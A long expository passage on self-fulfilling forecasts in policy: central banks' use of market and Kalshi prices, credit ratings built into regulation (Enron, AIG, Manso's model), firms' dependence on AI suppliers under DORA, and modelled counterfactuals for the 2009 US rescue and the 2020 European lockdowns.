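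Bond and colleagues suggest that a regulator could make prices more useful by watching more than one type of security, publishing its own information, or setting up a market that pays out if the regulator intervenes. In the example, a share price of 60 together with a near-certain replacement would identify the company with the bad chief executive.

Investors also have less reason to look for information if policy cancels its effect on prices. In the simplified model, an investor who discovers that u is 7 instead of 6 can expect the forecast to change by 0.5 if b k = 1, but by only 0.01 if b k = 99. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, find that a government can therefore do better by committing in advance to limit its use of market prices. The commitment is hard to keep, because once a price exists, the government does best by using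 all the information in it.

They also find that a government may want to keep some of its own information private, so that traders can still profit from what they know. This conflicts with the advice to publish from the earlier model, where investors' knowledge was taken as given. Here, that knowledge depends on the incentive to trade.

Investors may also start studying the government instead of the economy. In *China's Model of Managing the Financial System* (Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong, 2020), government trading stops markets from breaking down. But the unpredictable part of that trading also affects prices and can draw investors' attention away from how companies are doing.

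### A model of the bank's own

Bernanke and Woodford concluded that central banks can learn from private forecasts but must ultimately rely on their own *structural model*, a set of equations for how households, firms and interest rates affect one another. A bank can use the model to project the results of a policy before trying it. In *How Forward-Looking Is Optimal Monetary Policy?*, Woodford (2003) later found that a policy rule designed to work well whatever shocks occur almost inevitably needs such a model.

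Several central banks already worked in a similar way. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford describes how the central banks of England, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand base policy on their own projections, which they discuss in public. People can then question the reasoning behind a forecast, which is harder to do with a market price.

A central bank's own model is easier to justify than the ministry's, which was useful only in years when the predictor was missing. The bank's model is a fallback too, but the bank also uses it whenever it interprets a market forecast, because it has to separate what investors think about the economy from what they expect the bank to do. If the bank let its economists leave, it would lose both the fallback and much of the benefit of the market forecasts.

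The model can be hard to build after years of successful policy. If b k = 99 and u rises from 6 to 7, the bank raises its interest rate and inflation goes from 2.04 to 2.05. An economist who couldn't observe u would see higher interest rates followed by almost no change in inflation, and might conclude that interest rates have no effect.

Private forecasts can still add something to a good model. Athanasios Orphanides, then at the Fed, and a co-author found that these forecasts add nothing if people understand the economy perfectly, because the bank could calculate them from economic data. But if people are still learning how the economy works, their expectations change over time in ways that are useful for the bank to know.

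Fed officials describe using market prices with this kind of caution. Bernanke said in his 2004 speech that the Fed watches what markets expect it to do as a check on its communication, but that trying to meet those expectations "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors". Mester, who then led the Cleveland Fed, repeated the warning in her speech *Hall of Mirrors* (2020) that worrying too much about market expectations makes asset prices less informative.

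Richard Clarida, then the Fed's vice chair, explained in *Financial Markets and Monetary Policy* (Clarida, 2020) how he guarded against this. He compared market prices with surveys and statistical models, and gave surveys at least as much weight as prices when the two disagreed. One of the models estimated the economy's normal interest rate without using asset prices other than the short-term interest rate. He concluded that the Fed does not have a hall-of-mirrors problem.

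That is an insider's judgement, but the method is close to what Bernanke and Woodford recommended. Its weakness is that the sources may not be independent. Clarida gives more weight to signals that agree, but surveys and prices could agree only because the people who answer the surveys also follow the markets and the Fed's speeches.

### Kalshi and the Fed in 2026

Prediction markets have given central banks a new set of forecasts. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Fed staff working paper, studies Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events such as the next inflation figure. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens, so its price is roughly the market's probability. If a contract on interest rates ending above 4% costs $0.40 and one on rates ending above 4.25% costs $0.22, the implied chance that rates end between the two is 18%.

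The paper covers markets, some dating back to 2021, on inflation, unemployment, growth and the Fed's decisions. For growth, unemployment and core inflation (which leaves out food and energy), no other actively traded market provides a full range of probabilities. The table gives the average size of the forecast errors on the day of each announcement, in percentage points. The Kalshi column uses the median forecast.

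| | Kalshi | Comparison forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.063 | 0.081 (economists) |
| Core inflation | 0.080 | 0.070 (economists) |
| Unemployment | 0.107 | 0.109 (economists) |
| Fed interest rate | 0.000 | 0.010 (futures) |

Only the differences for headline inflation and the Fed's rate are statistically significant, and the inflation difference only at the 10% level. Kalshi's record on interest rates is perfect, but its advantage over futures comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were unsure whether the Fed would cut by a quarter or half a point and Kalshi's prices leaned towards the half point that followed. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's errors are similar to those of the professionals the New York Fed surveys.

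Diercks and colleagues recommend Kalshi as a "valuable complement" to existing forecasts for research and policy, and suggest that the Fed use it to check whether markets have understood its messages. They do not consider whether Kalshi's prices would become less informative if the Fed relied on them.

How much this matters depends on the contract. The Fed's next decision can hardly affect next month's inflation figure, because interest rates work with a long delay, so reacting to that forecast does little to distort it. Forecasts of inflation a year or more ahead are closer to Bernanke and Woodford's case. Markets on the Fed's own decisions are the most circular. Kalshi's probability of a rate cut in July 2025, for example, rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell after a strong employment report. The Fed could learn from the rise how traders had interpreted its own officials.

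The Fed tends to signal its decisions in advance, which probably explains much of Kalshi's accuracy in predicting them. That accuracy is therefore poor evidence that traders know which interest rate the economy needs.

Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* reported that Kalshi's chief executive called the study "incredible". It also cited other researchers' evidence that Kalshi's traders overvalue unlikely outcomes. The Fed has not endorsed the findings. Its page for the paper by Diercks and colleagues, last updated in August 2026, states that the paper represents only its authors' views. The week the paper was released, the chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, promised to defend the agency's exclusive authority over prediction markets against states trying to block them.

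Later research focuses more on feedback. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that published probabilities of Fed decisions now help organise how investors price assets and protect against losses, as well as summarising opinion. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when a central bank makes its policy predictable, market prices reflect the bank's own guidance, and connects this to the current debate about how much of its plans the Fed should reveal.

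Manipulation is another concern, and *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists recent work on it. Diercks and colleagues cite earlier research showing that prediction markets can stay reliable even when someone tries to manipulate them. But the reward for manipulation would grow if the Fed acted on the markets' prices. Kalshi limits each trader's exposure to $7 million per market, while a change in interest rates could be worth far more to a large bondholder.

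The Fed's next meeting, on December 9, shows how markets could put pressure on officials. In early November 2026, traders put a 75% chance on the Fed raising its target range by a quarter point, to 4%–4.25%, according to EconoTimes's *Kalshi prices 75% chance of higher Fed rate band in December*. If the only alternative is no change, those odds imply an expected rise of about 0.19 points. Bernanke's 2004 speech cites an estimate that an unexpected quarter-point rise lowers share prices by about 1%, while an expected one has almost no effect. If the effect is proportional to the surprise in both directions, a rise would lower share prices by about 0.25%, and no change would raise them by about 0.75%.

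Officials who wanted to avoid surprising investors would therefore lean towards raising rates. If traders came to expect that, the 75% would partly measure how reluctant they think officials are to surprise them, and the Fed would learn less from it about whether the economy needs higher rates.

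## Credit ratings written into financial rules, and the attempt to remove them

Regulators and firms wrote credit ratings into laws and contracts, which fixed in advance how much weight these forecasts would carry, whereas a central bank can decide at every meeting how much weight to give a forecast. A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. AAA is the highest, grades down to BBB− count as *investment grade*, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". The grades have been informative on the whole, with fewer than 1% of AAA bonds defaulting within ten years, compared with about 20% of BB bonds within fifteen.

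### How a forecast became a rule

John Moody first published ratings in 1909, for investors in American railway bonds who had few other sources of information. In the 1930s the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, began using ratings in regulation. Banks at first had to mark down their junk bonds, and later could not buy any. After the Penn Central Railroad defaulted in 1970 on bonds that no agency had rated, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told brokers to count junk bonds at a larger discount when calculating their capital. By 2002, at least eight federal statutes, 47 federal regulations and more than 100 state laws referred to the ratings of officially recognised agencies. The only agencies with that status were Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

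The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (2002) told the SEC that these laws gave the agencies enormous weight, because they restricted which bonds insurers, banks and pension funds could buy. The international bank rules known as Basel II also used ratings to set how much capital banks needed. Under their simpler method, a bank lending $100 million to a company needed $1.6 million of capital if the company was rated AA− or better, $4 million if it was in the A range and $8 million if it was BBB. A downgrade therefore made a loan more expensive to hold, even for a bank whose own staff thought the borrower was sound.

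Private contracts contained *rating triggers*, clauses that let a lender or trading partner demand early repayment, cash or higher interest after a downgrade. Each trigger protects the lender when the borrower weakens, but a borrower with many of them has to find the most cash just when borrowing is hardest.

### Enron, November 2001

Enron, an energy trader and then the seventh-largest company in America, depended heavily on its credit rating. Trading partners would not deal with a junk-rated firm, and several of its agreements had rating triggers. By November 5, 2001, after revelations about partnerships that hid its debts, Enron had used up a $3 billion line of credit, and Moody's and S&P rated it two grades above junk. It hoped to merge with Dynegy, a rival.

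According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003), a Moody's committee decided on the evening of November 7 to cut Enron to junk. Its members thought that Enron could not stay investment grade without the merger, and that the merger agreement made it too easy for Dynegy to leave. One condition that would let Dynegy leave was a fall in Enron's credit rating. Either rating could therefore have proved correct, because a junk rating would have ended the merger and an investment-grade rating would have kept it alive.

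Moody's told Enron of its decision the next morning. Within an hour the heads of J.P. Morgan Chase called Moody's, and a Citigroup executive called after them. They warned that Enron's collapse would disrupt energy and financial markets, and Moody's officials replied that this was a matter for the government. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary then at Citigroup, asked a Treasury official about contacting the rating agencies, but the official refused to contact them.

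Moody's changed its mind after J.P. Morgan Chase offered another $250 million and Dynegy gave up the clauses that worried Moody's. Dropping those clauses also made the outcome less sensitive to the rating. On November 9, Moody's cut Enron only to the lowest investment grade. The committee's staff concluded that new information had persuaded Moody's, and that nobody had put improper pressure on it.

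The reprieve lasted 19 days. S&P's downgrade on November 9 had activated a $690 million trigger that none of the agencies had known about. The merger then fell apart, and on November 28 all three agencies cut Enron to junk, each by at least five grades. De Rouffignac (2001) reported in *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk* that the downgrade brought forward $3.3 billion of payments. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

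CNN (2002), which put the triggers at $3.9 billion, suggested that the agencies may have had no way to signal Enron's troubles without bankrupting it within days. That was probably true by November, but it does not excuse the earlier ratings. The Senate committee found that the agencies had accepted what Enron's officials told them and asked few probing questions. The triggers also did not create the fraud that had weakened Enron. An honest rating a year earlier might have given Enron time to renegotiate its debts, or it might only have made the collapse happen sooner.

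### AIG, September 2008

AIG, an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets, had sold *credit default swaps*, which insure bonds against default. At the end of 2007 they covered $527 billion of debt, including $78 billion of complex securities largely exposed to property loans. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) explains that AIG usually had to hand over cash as collateral only if the insured securities lost more than a set percentage of their value, and that this threshold often depended on AIG's own rating. The threshold with the French bank Société Générale was 8%, as long as AIG and the insured securities kept ratings of around AA.

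For example, if $100 million of securities lose 10% of their value and the threshold is 8%, AIG owes the $2 million excess. If a downgrade then cuts the threshold to zero, AIG owes $10 million, even though the securities have lost no more value.

AIG had been through a small version of this in 2005, when the agencies took away its AAA rating and triggers forced it to post $1.16 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit rating woes sent AIG spiraling*. McDonald and Paulson note that AIG sold over half of its swaps on these securities after the 2005 downgrades, although it reportedly decided to stop selling them at the end of that year.

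AIG had also published a good forecast of what the next downgrade would do. ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) reprints the warning from AIG's August filing. National Mortgage News' *Downgrades Push AIG Closer to Brink* reports that AIG expected to owe a further $13.3 billion if both Moody's and S&P cut its rating by one grade. On September 15, 2008, Moody's, S&P and Fitch cut it by two or three grades. ProPublica puts the resulting demand at $14.5 billion, and AIG did not have the cash to meet it.

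The swaps on complex securities account for most of this.

| | September 12 | September 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral demanded | $23.4 billion | $32.0 billion |
| Collateral posted | $18.9 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Shortfall | $4.5 billion | $12.4 billion |

The triggers may not explain the whole increase. Société Générale's demand rose by $5.5 billion, but removing an 8% threshold on its $18.6 billion of contracts could add only about $1.5 billion. Other contract terms or lower valuations must explain the rest, and Lehman Brothers had failed the same day. S&P's reasons for the downgrade were also partly circular, because it cited AIG's "reduced flexibility in meeting additional collateral needs" and the downgrade then increased those needs.

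Besides posting collateral, AIG had to repay cash it had received for lending out bonds owned by its life insurers. It had invested much of that cash in mortgage securities. On September 15 borrowers returned bonds and took back $5.2 billion. The next day the Federal Reserve pledged $85 billion to save AIG.

McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG was short of sound assets as well as cash. It lost at least $21 billion on the lending business and more than $30 billion on the swaps. Without the rescue, eight of its eleven largest life insurance subsidiaries would have had negative capital. The downgrades therefore had more effect on when AIG ran out of cash than on how bad its investments were.

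### Two accurate ratings for the same firm

*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso 2011, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2013) shows how a rating agency can cause defaults without making a mistake. For example, a hypothetical firm pays 5% interest with a good rating and 9% with a poor one. Its chance of default is 2% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher rate. If the agency gives a good rating to every firm with less than a 5% chance of default, either rating would be accurate.

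In the full model, a firm's cash flow varies at random, and its owners choose how far cash flow can fall before they stop paying the firm's debts. The agency sets its ratings to match the resulting chance of default. If the agency becomes stricter, the firm pays more interest and the owners default sooner, which makes the stricter ratings accurate. Manso proves that the model always has a most lenient accurate policy, the "soft" equilibrium, and a most severe one, the "tough" equilibrium.

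The tough and soft policies are the same when the firm's interest rate does not depend on its rating, or when its cash flow rises and falls by random percentages with no tendency to return to a normal level. When cash flow does tend to return to normal, the two policies can differ greatly. In Manso's main numerical example, expected bankruptcy costs are about 10% of the firm's value under the tough policy and close to zero under the soft one.

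Accuracy alone does not determine which policy the agency should choose. The designers of AI oracles wanted to keep the AI from making this same choice, but Manso wants the agency to make it and to choose the outcome with fewer defaults. Manso suggests that the firm pay the agency a small fee for as long as the firm survives. The agency would still care most about accuracy, but would prefer the soft policy when both are accurate.

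Agencies already charge the firms they rate, which many critics blame for inflated ratings. Manso's model omits this conflict of interest, though his paper cites evidence that agencies favoured large issuers of mortgage securities. *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020) studies an agency that inflates its ratings. In its model, creditors still learn something from the ratings, but the agency can make the economy less efficient overall. The case for a fee therefore depends on the fee being small compared with the value of the agency's reputation, which is more plausible for one company among thousands than for a bank that issues a large share of mortgage securities.

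The agencies struggled with this circularity. Just after Enron's collapse, S&P explained that it did not usually count rating triggers against a company, because "to lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso points out that ignoring triggers makes ratings inaccurate, since a firm with triggers will default sooner than an identical firm without them. S&P partly changed its position in 2004.

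Moody's found in a 2002 survey that 87.5% of firms had rating triggers, and it began testing whether such firms could survive if the triggers went off. Manso objects that a firm can fail this test and still deserve a good rating, because the failure may happen only if the agency downgrades it. This is a sound objection to using the test to set ratings, since that would select the tough policy. The test is still useful to the firm, which can renegotiate its triggers or hold more cash.

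In the model, a small piece of bad news can also cause a large downgrade. If the news removes the soft equilibrium, the only accurate rating left may be many grades lower. Enron's rating fell at least five grades in a day, which fits this pattern, although the bad news in that case, the loss of the merger, was not small.

Competition between agencies does not necessarily help. Two agencies competing on accuracy will end up at the tough equilibrium if contracts use the lower of their ratings, and at the soft one if contracts use the higher. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. In Hudson's scheme for scoring predictors against each other, competition removed the incentive to mislead, but here nobody is misleading anyone, since the ratings are accurate in either equilibrium.

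### Taking ratings out of the rules

One remedy is to remove rules that automatically tie money to credit ratings. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed this in October 2010 in its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings*, and G20 leaders endorsed the plan the following month. The Board blamed the use of ratings in regulations for sudden mass reactions to downgrades. It also found that official use of ratings had reduced banks' and investors' "own capacity for credit risk assessment". The same loss of skill makes the finance ministry dependent on its predictor.

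The Board wanted regulators to remove ratings only after they had found safe alternatives, and expected that some firms would need years to build their own skills. Large banks would have to assess the credit risk of everything they held. Supervisors could limit how much of a portfolio relied only on ratings, or require more capital for assets that a bank had not assessed itself. Banks would publish the share they had not assessed, a reasonable measure of their reliance on ratings. The Board also told firms not to use downgrades as automatic triggers for large collateral calls like those AIG faced.

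It did not want to abolish ratings, which help small investors who cannot afford their own analysts. It also warned that banks might grade their own assets too generously.

The United States had already passed a stricter law. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, signed in July 2010, gave federal agencies one year to review their rules. They then had to remove any reference to ratings and substitute a standard of creditworthiness they considered appropriate, even if they could not find a good one. Bank regulators told Congress in 2011 that they were struggling to find a substitute that distinguished between risks as well as ratings did and was practical for small banks.

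From 2013, national banks could buy a bond if they themselves judged that the issuer had an adequate capacity to repay it. New capital rules required the same capital for nearly all company loans, whether the borrower was strong or weak. This removed the jump in required capital after a downgrade, but also the reward for lending to safer companies. For securities that bundle many loans, banks calculated the required capital with a formula based on the capital required for the loans themselves, how many were in arrears and who would bear the first losses. The SEC was still removing ratings from its rules in 2023.

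Europe moved more slowly. A European Commission consultation that ended in January 2011 drew about 100 responses. A 2013 EU regulation then barred financial firms from relying solely or mechanically on ratings, and set a goal of deleting references to ratings from EU law by 2020 if suitable alternatives existed. In 2016 the Commission concluded that no available alternative could fully replace ratings. The EU's revised bank capital rules, in force since January 2025, still use ratings in their standard method, although banks must also make their own checks on borrowers.

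American insurance regulators, who work at state level and so fall outside section 939A, still use ratings for most of the bonds that insurers hold. For mortgage securities, they replaced ratings in 2009 and 2010 with loss estimates from the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock. This left them dependent on forecasts from two firms instead of three rating agencies. The economists Bo Becker and Marcus Opp found no sign that the new estimates were biased, but the change greatly reduced the capital that insurers had to hold.

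The withdrawal of ratings from financial rules was therefore partial. American bank regulators removed them and accepted cruder rules in their place, while Europe kept them but asked firms to make their own assessments of credit risk as well. Neither approach shows what would happen if ratings disappeared, because the agencies kept publishing them and anyone could still look them up.

### Shared models and AI suppliers

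Firms that use AI can become dependent on a supplier even when no law requires them to use it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of British financial firms' uses of AI came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all those named.

The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that an outage at a major supplier could disrupt many firms at once if they could not switch quickly to another. The Financial Stability Board raised similar concerns in October 2025 about generative AI, which relies on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models, and found that authorities lacked good data on these dependencies. In January 2026 the House of Commons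 Treasury Committee called for stress tests designed around AI.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 17, 2025. It requires a firm to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function, which can include an AI model. The strategy must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract. The firm must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. Its contract must also provide for a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

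DORA requires firms to test their exit plans sufficiently and review them periodically. But it does not require a firm to work without the supplier during a test, so a firm might count a meeting where staff talk through the steps as a test.

National supervisors enforce these duties and can penalise firms that break them. European authorities also directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business is developing AI models. A critical supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. If it leaves serious risks unaddressed, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order firms to stop using it. Because firms would then lose a service they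 depend on, supervisors can safely give that order only if firms' exit plans work.

### An exit plan that nobody has rehearsed

Even without a rehearsal, a written plan can reduce the withdrawal loss, mainly through the contract. For example, a bank might lose $1 million a day without its AI fraud detection system. Its plan allows 30 days for a replacement, but the work would really take 120 because nobody has tried connecting another system to the bank's data. If the contract requires the old supplier to keep working for 180 days, the bank loses nothing while it installs the replacement.

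If the supplier disappears overnight, the bank loses $120 million instead of the $30 million in its plan. A transition clause is little help when the supplier goes bankrupt or a government orders its removal, as the Pentagon did with Claude in 2026. The plan may save some time by listing contracts, data and possible replacements. But like the manual budget process in the ministry's emergency plan, it does not keep anyone in practice, and directors who trust the $30 million figure may hand over more work. AIG likewise had a good estimate of what it would owe, but the estimate did not provide the money to pay it.

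A realistic rehearsal would at least show the bank that it needs 120 days. Like the ministry with its regional offices, the bank could test withdrawal in parts by running the replacement on a small share of transactions or having analysts handle a random sample without the AI.

A bank may successfully rehearse a move to another AI supplier but be unable to make the move if other banks are leaving at the same time. If twenty banks use the same supplier and all name the same replacement, the replacement may not have the capacity for all of them. It might also run on the same cloud service as the original and fail with it. A single bank may not be able to see either problem. Supervisors are better placed to find them, because DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and share it with the authorities.

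## Estimates of disasters averted: the 2009 US rescue and the 2020 lockdowns

After the American financial rescue of 2008 and 2009, and again after Europe's first lockdowns in 2020, researchers used models to estimate the disaster that policy had prevented. These estimates describe the absence of a policy rather than a forecaster, but officials have the same trouble judging them as they do predictions of collapse without a forecasting system. A government can't rerun a crisis without its policies, so nobody can check the estimates against what would have happened. In both cases, people used the estimates to argue for more of the policy.

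### An American depression that did not happen

By the summer of 2010, unemployment was 9.5% and many Americans thought the rescue had failed. Congress had approved $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, which put money into banks and carmakers, and $787 billion for tax cuts and spending. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist, and Mark Zandi, chief economist at the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics, thought both programmes had worked. Blinder (2010) told the Senate Budget Committee that the public debate had seemed "long on rhetoric, short on analytics".

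In *How the Great Recession Was Brought to an End* (2010), Blinder and Zandi used a statistical model to simulate the economy from 2008 to 2012 four times. One run included every policy, one left out the financial rescue, one left out the stimulus, and one left out both.

The stimulus was easy to remove from the model because it already contained estimates of how much each kind of spending or tax cut adds to output within a year, such as $1.74 for a dollar of food stamps and $0.32 for a dollar cut from corporate taxes.

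The financial rescue had no precedent, so Blinder and Zandi treated it as a way of lowering *credit spreads*, the extra interest that private borrowers pay compared with the government. In their equation for banks' borrowing costs, the spread rises with unpaid loans and bank failures, and falls as banks raise capital, a term they added for this exercise. In the model, banks raise less capital without the rescue, so loans cost more and people and companies spend less. The actual spread had fallen from a peak of 4.5 percentage points to about a quarter of a point. The crucial judgement was how much of that fall to attribute to policy, and they tried several assumptions.

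| | With the policies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output, peak to trough | about 4% | close to 12% |
| Jobs lost, peak to trough | about 8 million | 16.6 million |
| Highest unemployment rate | 10% | 16.5% |
| Change in prices in 2010 | +1.8% | −2.4% |

The two programmes also reinforced each other. Removing the stimulus alone lowers employment in 2010 by 2.7 million jobs, and removing the rescue alone lowers it by 4.5 million, but removing both lowers it by 8.4 million. The stimulus therefore adds 2.7 million jobs with the rescue in place and 3.9 million without it. Blinder and Zandi give the example of tax credits for homebuyers, which raised house prices and so reduced banks' losses.

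Journalists and campaigners soon repeated the figures. Barr (2010), in *The silver lining in the high jobless rate*, presented 9.5% unemployment as good by comparison with 16.5%, and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, published a chart titled *Without federal intervention, unemployment would be near 16%*. The Colorado Independent's *Top analysts find government action saved U.S. economy* (2010) reported that output would have been 6.5% lower, but Blinder and Zandi's corrected paper gives 11.5%. The 6.5% is close to the difference between the two growth rates for 2010, which leaves out the output already lost in 2009.

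At a Senate hearing in September 2010 where Blinder also appeared, Zandi credited the policies with most of the turnaround (Zandi 2010, *Assessing the Federal Policy Response to the Economic Crisis*). In their earlier paper, the two had openly said that this mattered because the economy was still weak and might need more government support.

### Whether the model assumed its answer

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that anyone who uses a Keynesian model to look for Keynesian effects will find them. In such models, output depends on total spending in the short run. The institute cited the economist Arnold Kling, who said the model would have produced all the same results if run three years earlier.

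This objection is largely right about the stimulus. A dollar of food stamps adds $1.74 in the simulation because that figure was already in the model, and nothing that happened in 2009 entered the calculation. The objection is weaker for the rescue, because the equations for credit spreads use events from the crisis. But spreads fell as the policies took effect, and panics can also fade without help. An equation fitted to this one episode can't easily separate the effect of the policies from a panic fading by itself.

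Unemployment after the 2009 stimulus could do little to settle whether the stimulus had worked. In January 2009 the incoming administration predicted a much lower unemployment rate than actually followed, and critics called the stimulus a failure because it did not keep the rate below 8%. Blinder and Zandi replied that the rate was already above 8% when the stimulus became law, and that most forecasters had underestimated the recession. They argued that the error, if anything, suggested the stimulus should have been larger.

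The observed unemployment rate is what the rate would have been without the policy, minus the reduction due to the policy. For 2010, Blinder and Zandi's figures are roughly 15.2 − 5.4 = 9.8, but 11 − 1.2 also gives 9.8. The reply about the starting point was sound, since anyone can check when unemployment passed 8%. It shows that the original forecast of unemployment without the policy was too low, but not how much the policy reduced unemployment.

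The two economists repeated the exercise in 2015 for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), another think tank. CBPP's *The Financial Crisis* estimates that the policies raised output in 2010 by 13.5% and added 8.5 million jobs. The output estimate is close to the earlier one, since output that is 11.5% lower without the policies is about 13% higher with them. CBPP also estimates that output would have fallen by close to 14% without the policies, up from the earlier 12%. The same economists again used Moody's Analytics figures, so the agreement does not show that a different method would give the same answer.

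A better test of the stimulus compares states that received different amounts of money for reasons unrelated to their own recessions. This comparison can show whether extra money created jobs in one state relative to another, but it misses effects that all states share, such as a calmer banking system. The financial rescue accounts for more of the benefit than the stimulus in Blinder and Zandi's simulation.

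### A forecast meant to defeat itself

On March 16, 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Report 9*, which forecast about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour. The report called that scenario unlikely. Such a forecast is meant to prompt action that keeps it from coming true, and Britain went into lockdown a week later.

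England had recorded 45,130 deaths by June 1. That number does not show whether Report 9 was right, because its forecast was for an option Britain did not take.

Other modellers got broadly similar results. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) used a separate model and projected about 350,000 deaths in an uncontrolled British epidemic. The agreement is some evidence that neither team had made a gross error about how fast the virus spread or how often it killed. But both projections assume that people carry on as normal, so the agreement is not evidence of how people would have behaved.

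### How the world without lockdowns was computed

In June 2020 another Imperial team, led by Seth Flaxman, estimated in *Nature* that government measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by May 4. Its range was 2.8 to 3.5 million. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, had set out the method in April for a slightly larger group of countries. It works as follows:

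1. Collect the number of deaths each day. *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies* explains that researchers considered deaths more reliable than reported cases.
2. Work back to infections, using the share of infected people who die and the time from infection to death, which averages about 23 days.
3. Infer the reproduction number R, the average number of people that each infected person infects.
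4. Explain changes in R by government measures, such as closing schools, banning public events and ordering a lockdown.
5. Find the starting value of R and the effects of the measures that best fit the deaths.
6. Remove every measure, run the epidemic again, and subtract the deaths in the fitted epidemic from the deaths in this one.

Leaving out an adjustment that lets the effect of lockdown vary between countries, the equation for step 4 is

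R = R₀ × exp(−(α₁I₁ + α₂I₂ + … + α₆I₆)).

R₀ is the starting value of R. Each I is 1 if a measure is in force and 0 if not, and the matching α is that measure's strength. When every I is 0, the exponential equals 1 and R stays at R₀. The epidemic then slows only as fewer people are left to infect.

The team centred its initial assumptions on an R₀ of 3.28. The *Nature* paper estimated that lockdown cut transmission by 81%, which would reduce R from 3.28 to 0.62. At those values, 100 infections would lead to about 3,500 new ones in the third round of infection, after about 20 days, without lockdown and 24 with it. Because the gap multiplies with every round, a few weeks are enough to produce millions of deaths in the simulation without lockdown.

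The team says its initial assumptions treated measures as equally likely to raise or lower transmission. That is true of each measure alone, which had about a 48% chance of not reducing R before any data were added. But the same assumptions give a 95% chance that all the measures together reduce R. This is reasonable, since few people would doubt that closing schools, events and workplaces reduces infections. It does mean that the model relied on the data more for the size of the effect than for its direction.

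### What the critics disputed

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, object that the model leaves out the fall in transmission as people become immune. This criticism is weak. The method published in April multiplies R by the share of people still susceptible. According to a Johns Hopkins review, the team estimated that only 3.2% to 4.0% of the population had caught the virus by May 4. With R₀ at 3.28, about 70% would have had to catch it before immunity alone brought R below 1, which is at least 17 times the team's estimate.

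Voluntary caution is a more serious problem, because people who see hospitals filling up may stay at home before anyone orders them to. *The lockdown effect*, a study of Sweden, notes that several models ignore this and attribute every change in infections to government measures. Flaxman and colleagues state that they assume people respond to measures immediately instead of changing their behaviour gradually. Lewis (2020), in a critique on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, concludes that their study therefore provides no information about how much the measures contributed in total.

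The example below shows how much the estimates depend on this assumption. Suppose 500 people per million died in the real epidemic and 1% of infections are fatal. The first column gives the value R would have settled at if the government had done nothing. Each simulated epidemic runs its full course.

| R with no policy | Share infected | Deaths per million | Deaths averted per million |
|---|---|---|---|
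| 3.28 | 96% | 9,600 | 9,100 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 5,800 | 5,300 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 1,800 | 1,300 |

If people became cautious at the same time as governments acted, all four rows fit the same record of deaths. Flaxman and colleagues' method always uses the first row.

Soltesz and colleagues raised a different objection in *Nature* in December 2020. They reran the original code and found that it could not reliably estimate the effect of each measure, though they did not doubt that the measures had helped. Governments had introduced several within days of one another, so the data mostly reflect their combined effect. In the model, the ban on public events had a large effect in Sweden, which never locked down, but not elsewhere.

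The Imperial team published a reply defending its finding on lockdown. *The coronavirus response* notes that the team had already conceded in its original paper that the timing made it impossible to identify the individual effects of the other measures.

Chin and colleagues (2021) compared this model with another from Imperial, which estimated R from how much people moved around. The second model fitted the data better, and in it lockdown had little or no benefit because R was already low when lockdown began. The comparison is good evidence that the estimated effect of lockdown depends heavily on the choice of model. It is weaker evidence that government action did little, because people also moved around less when governments closed schools and banned events, and a model based on movement does not separate this effect from people choosing to stay at home.

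### Comparing places, dates and methods

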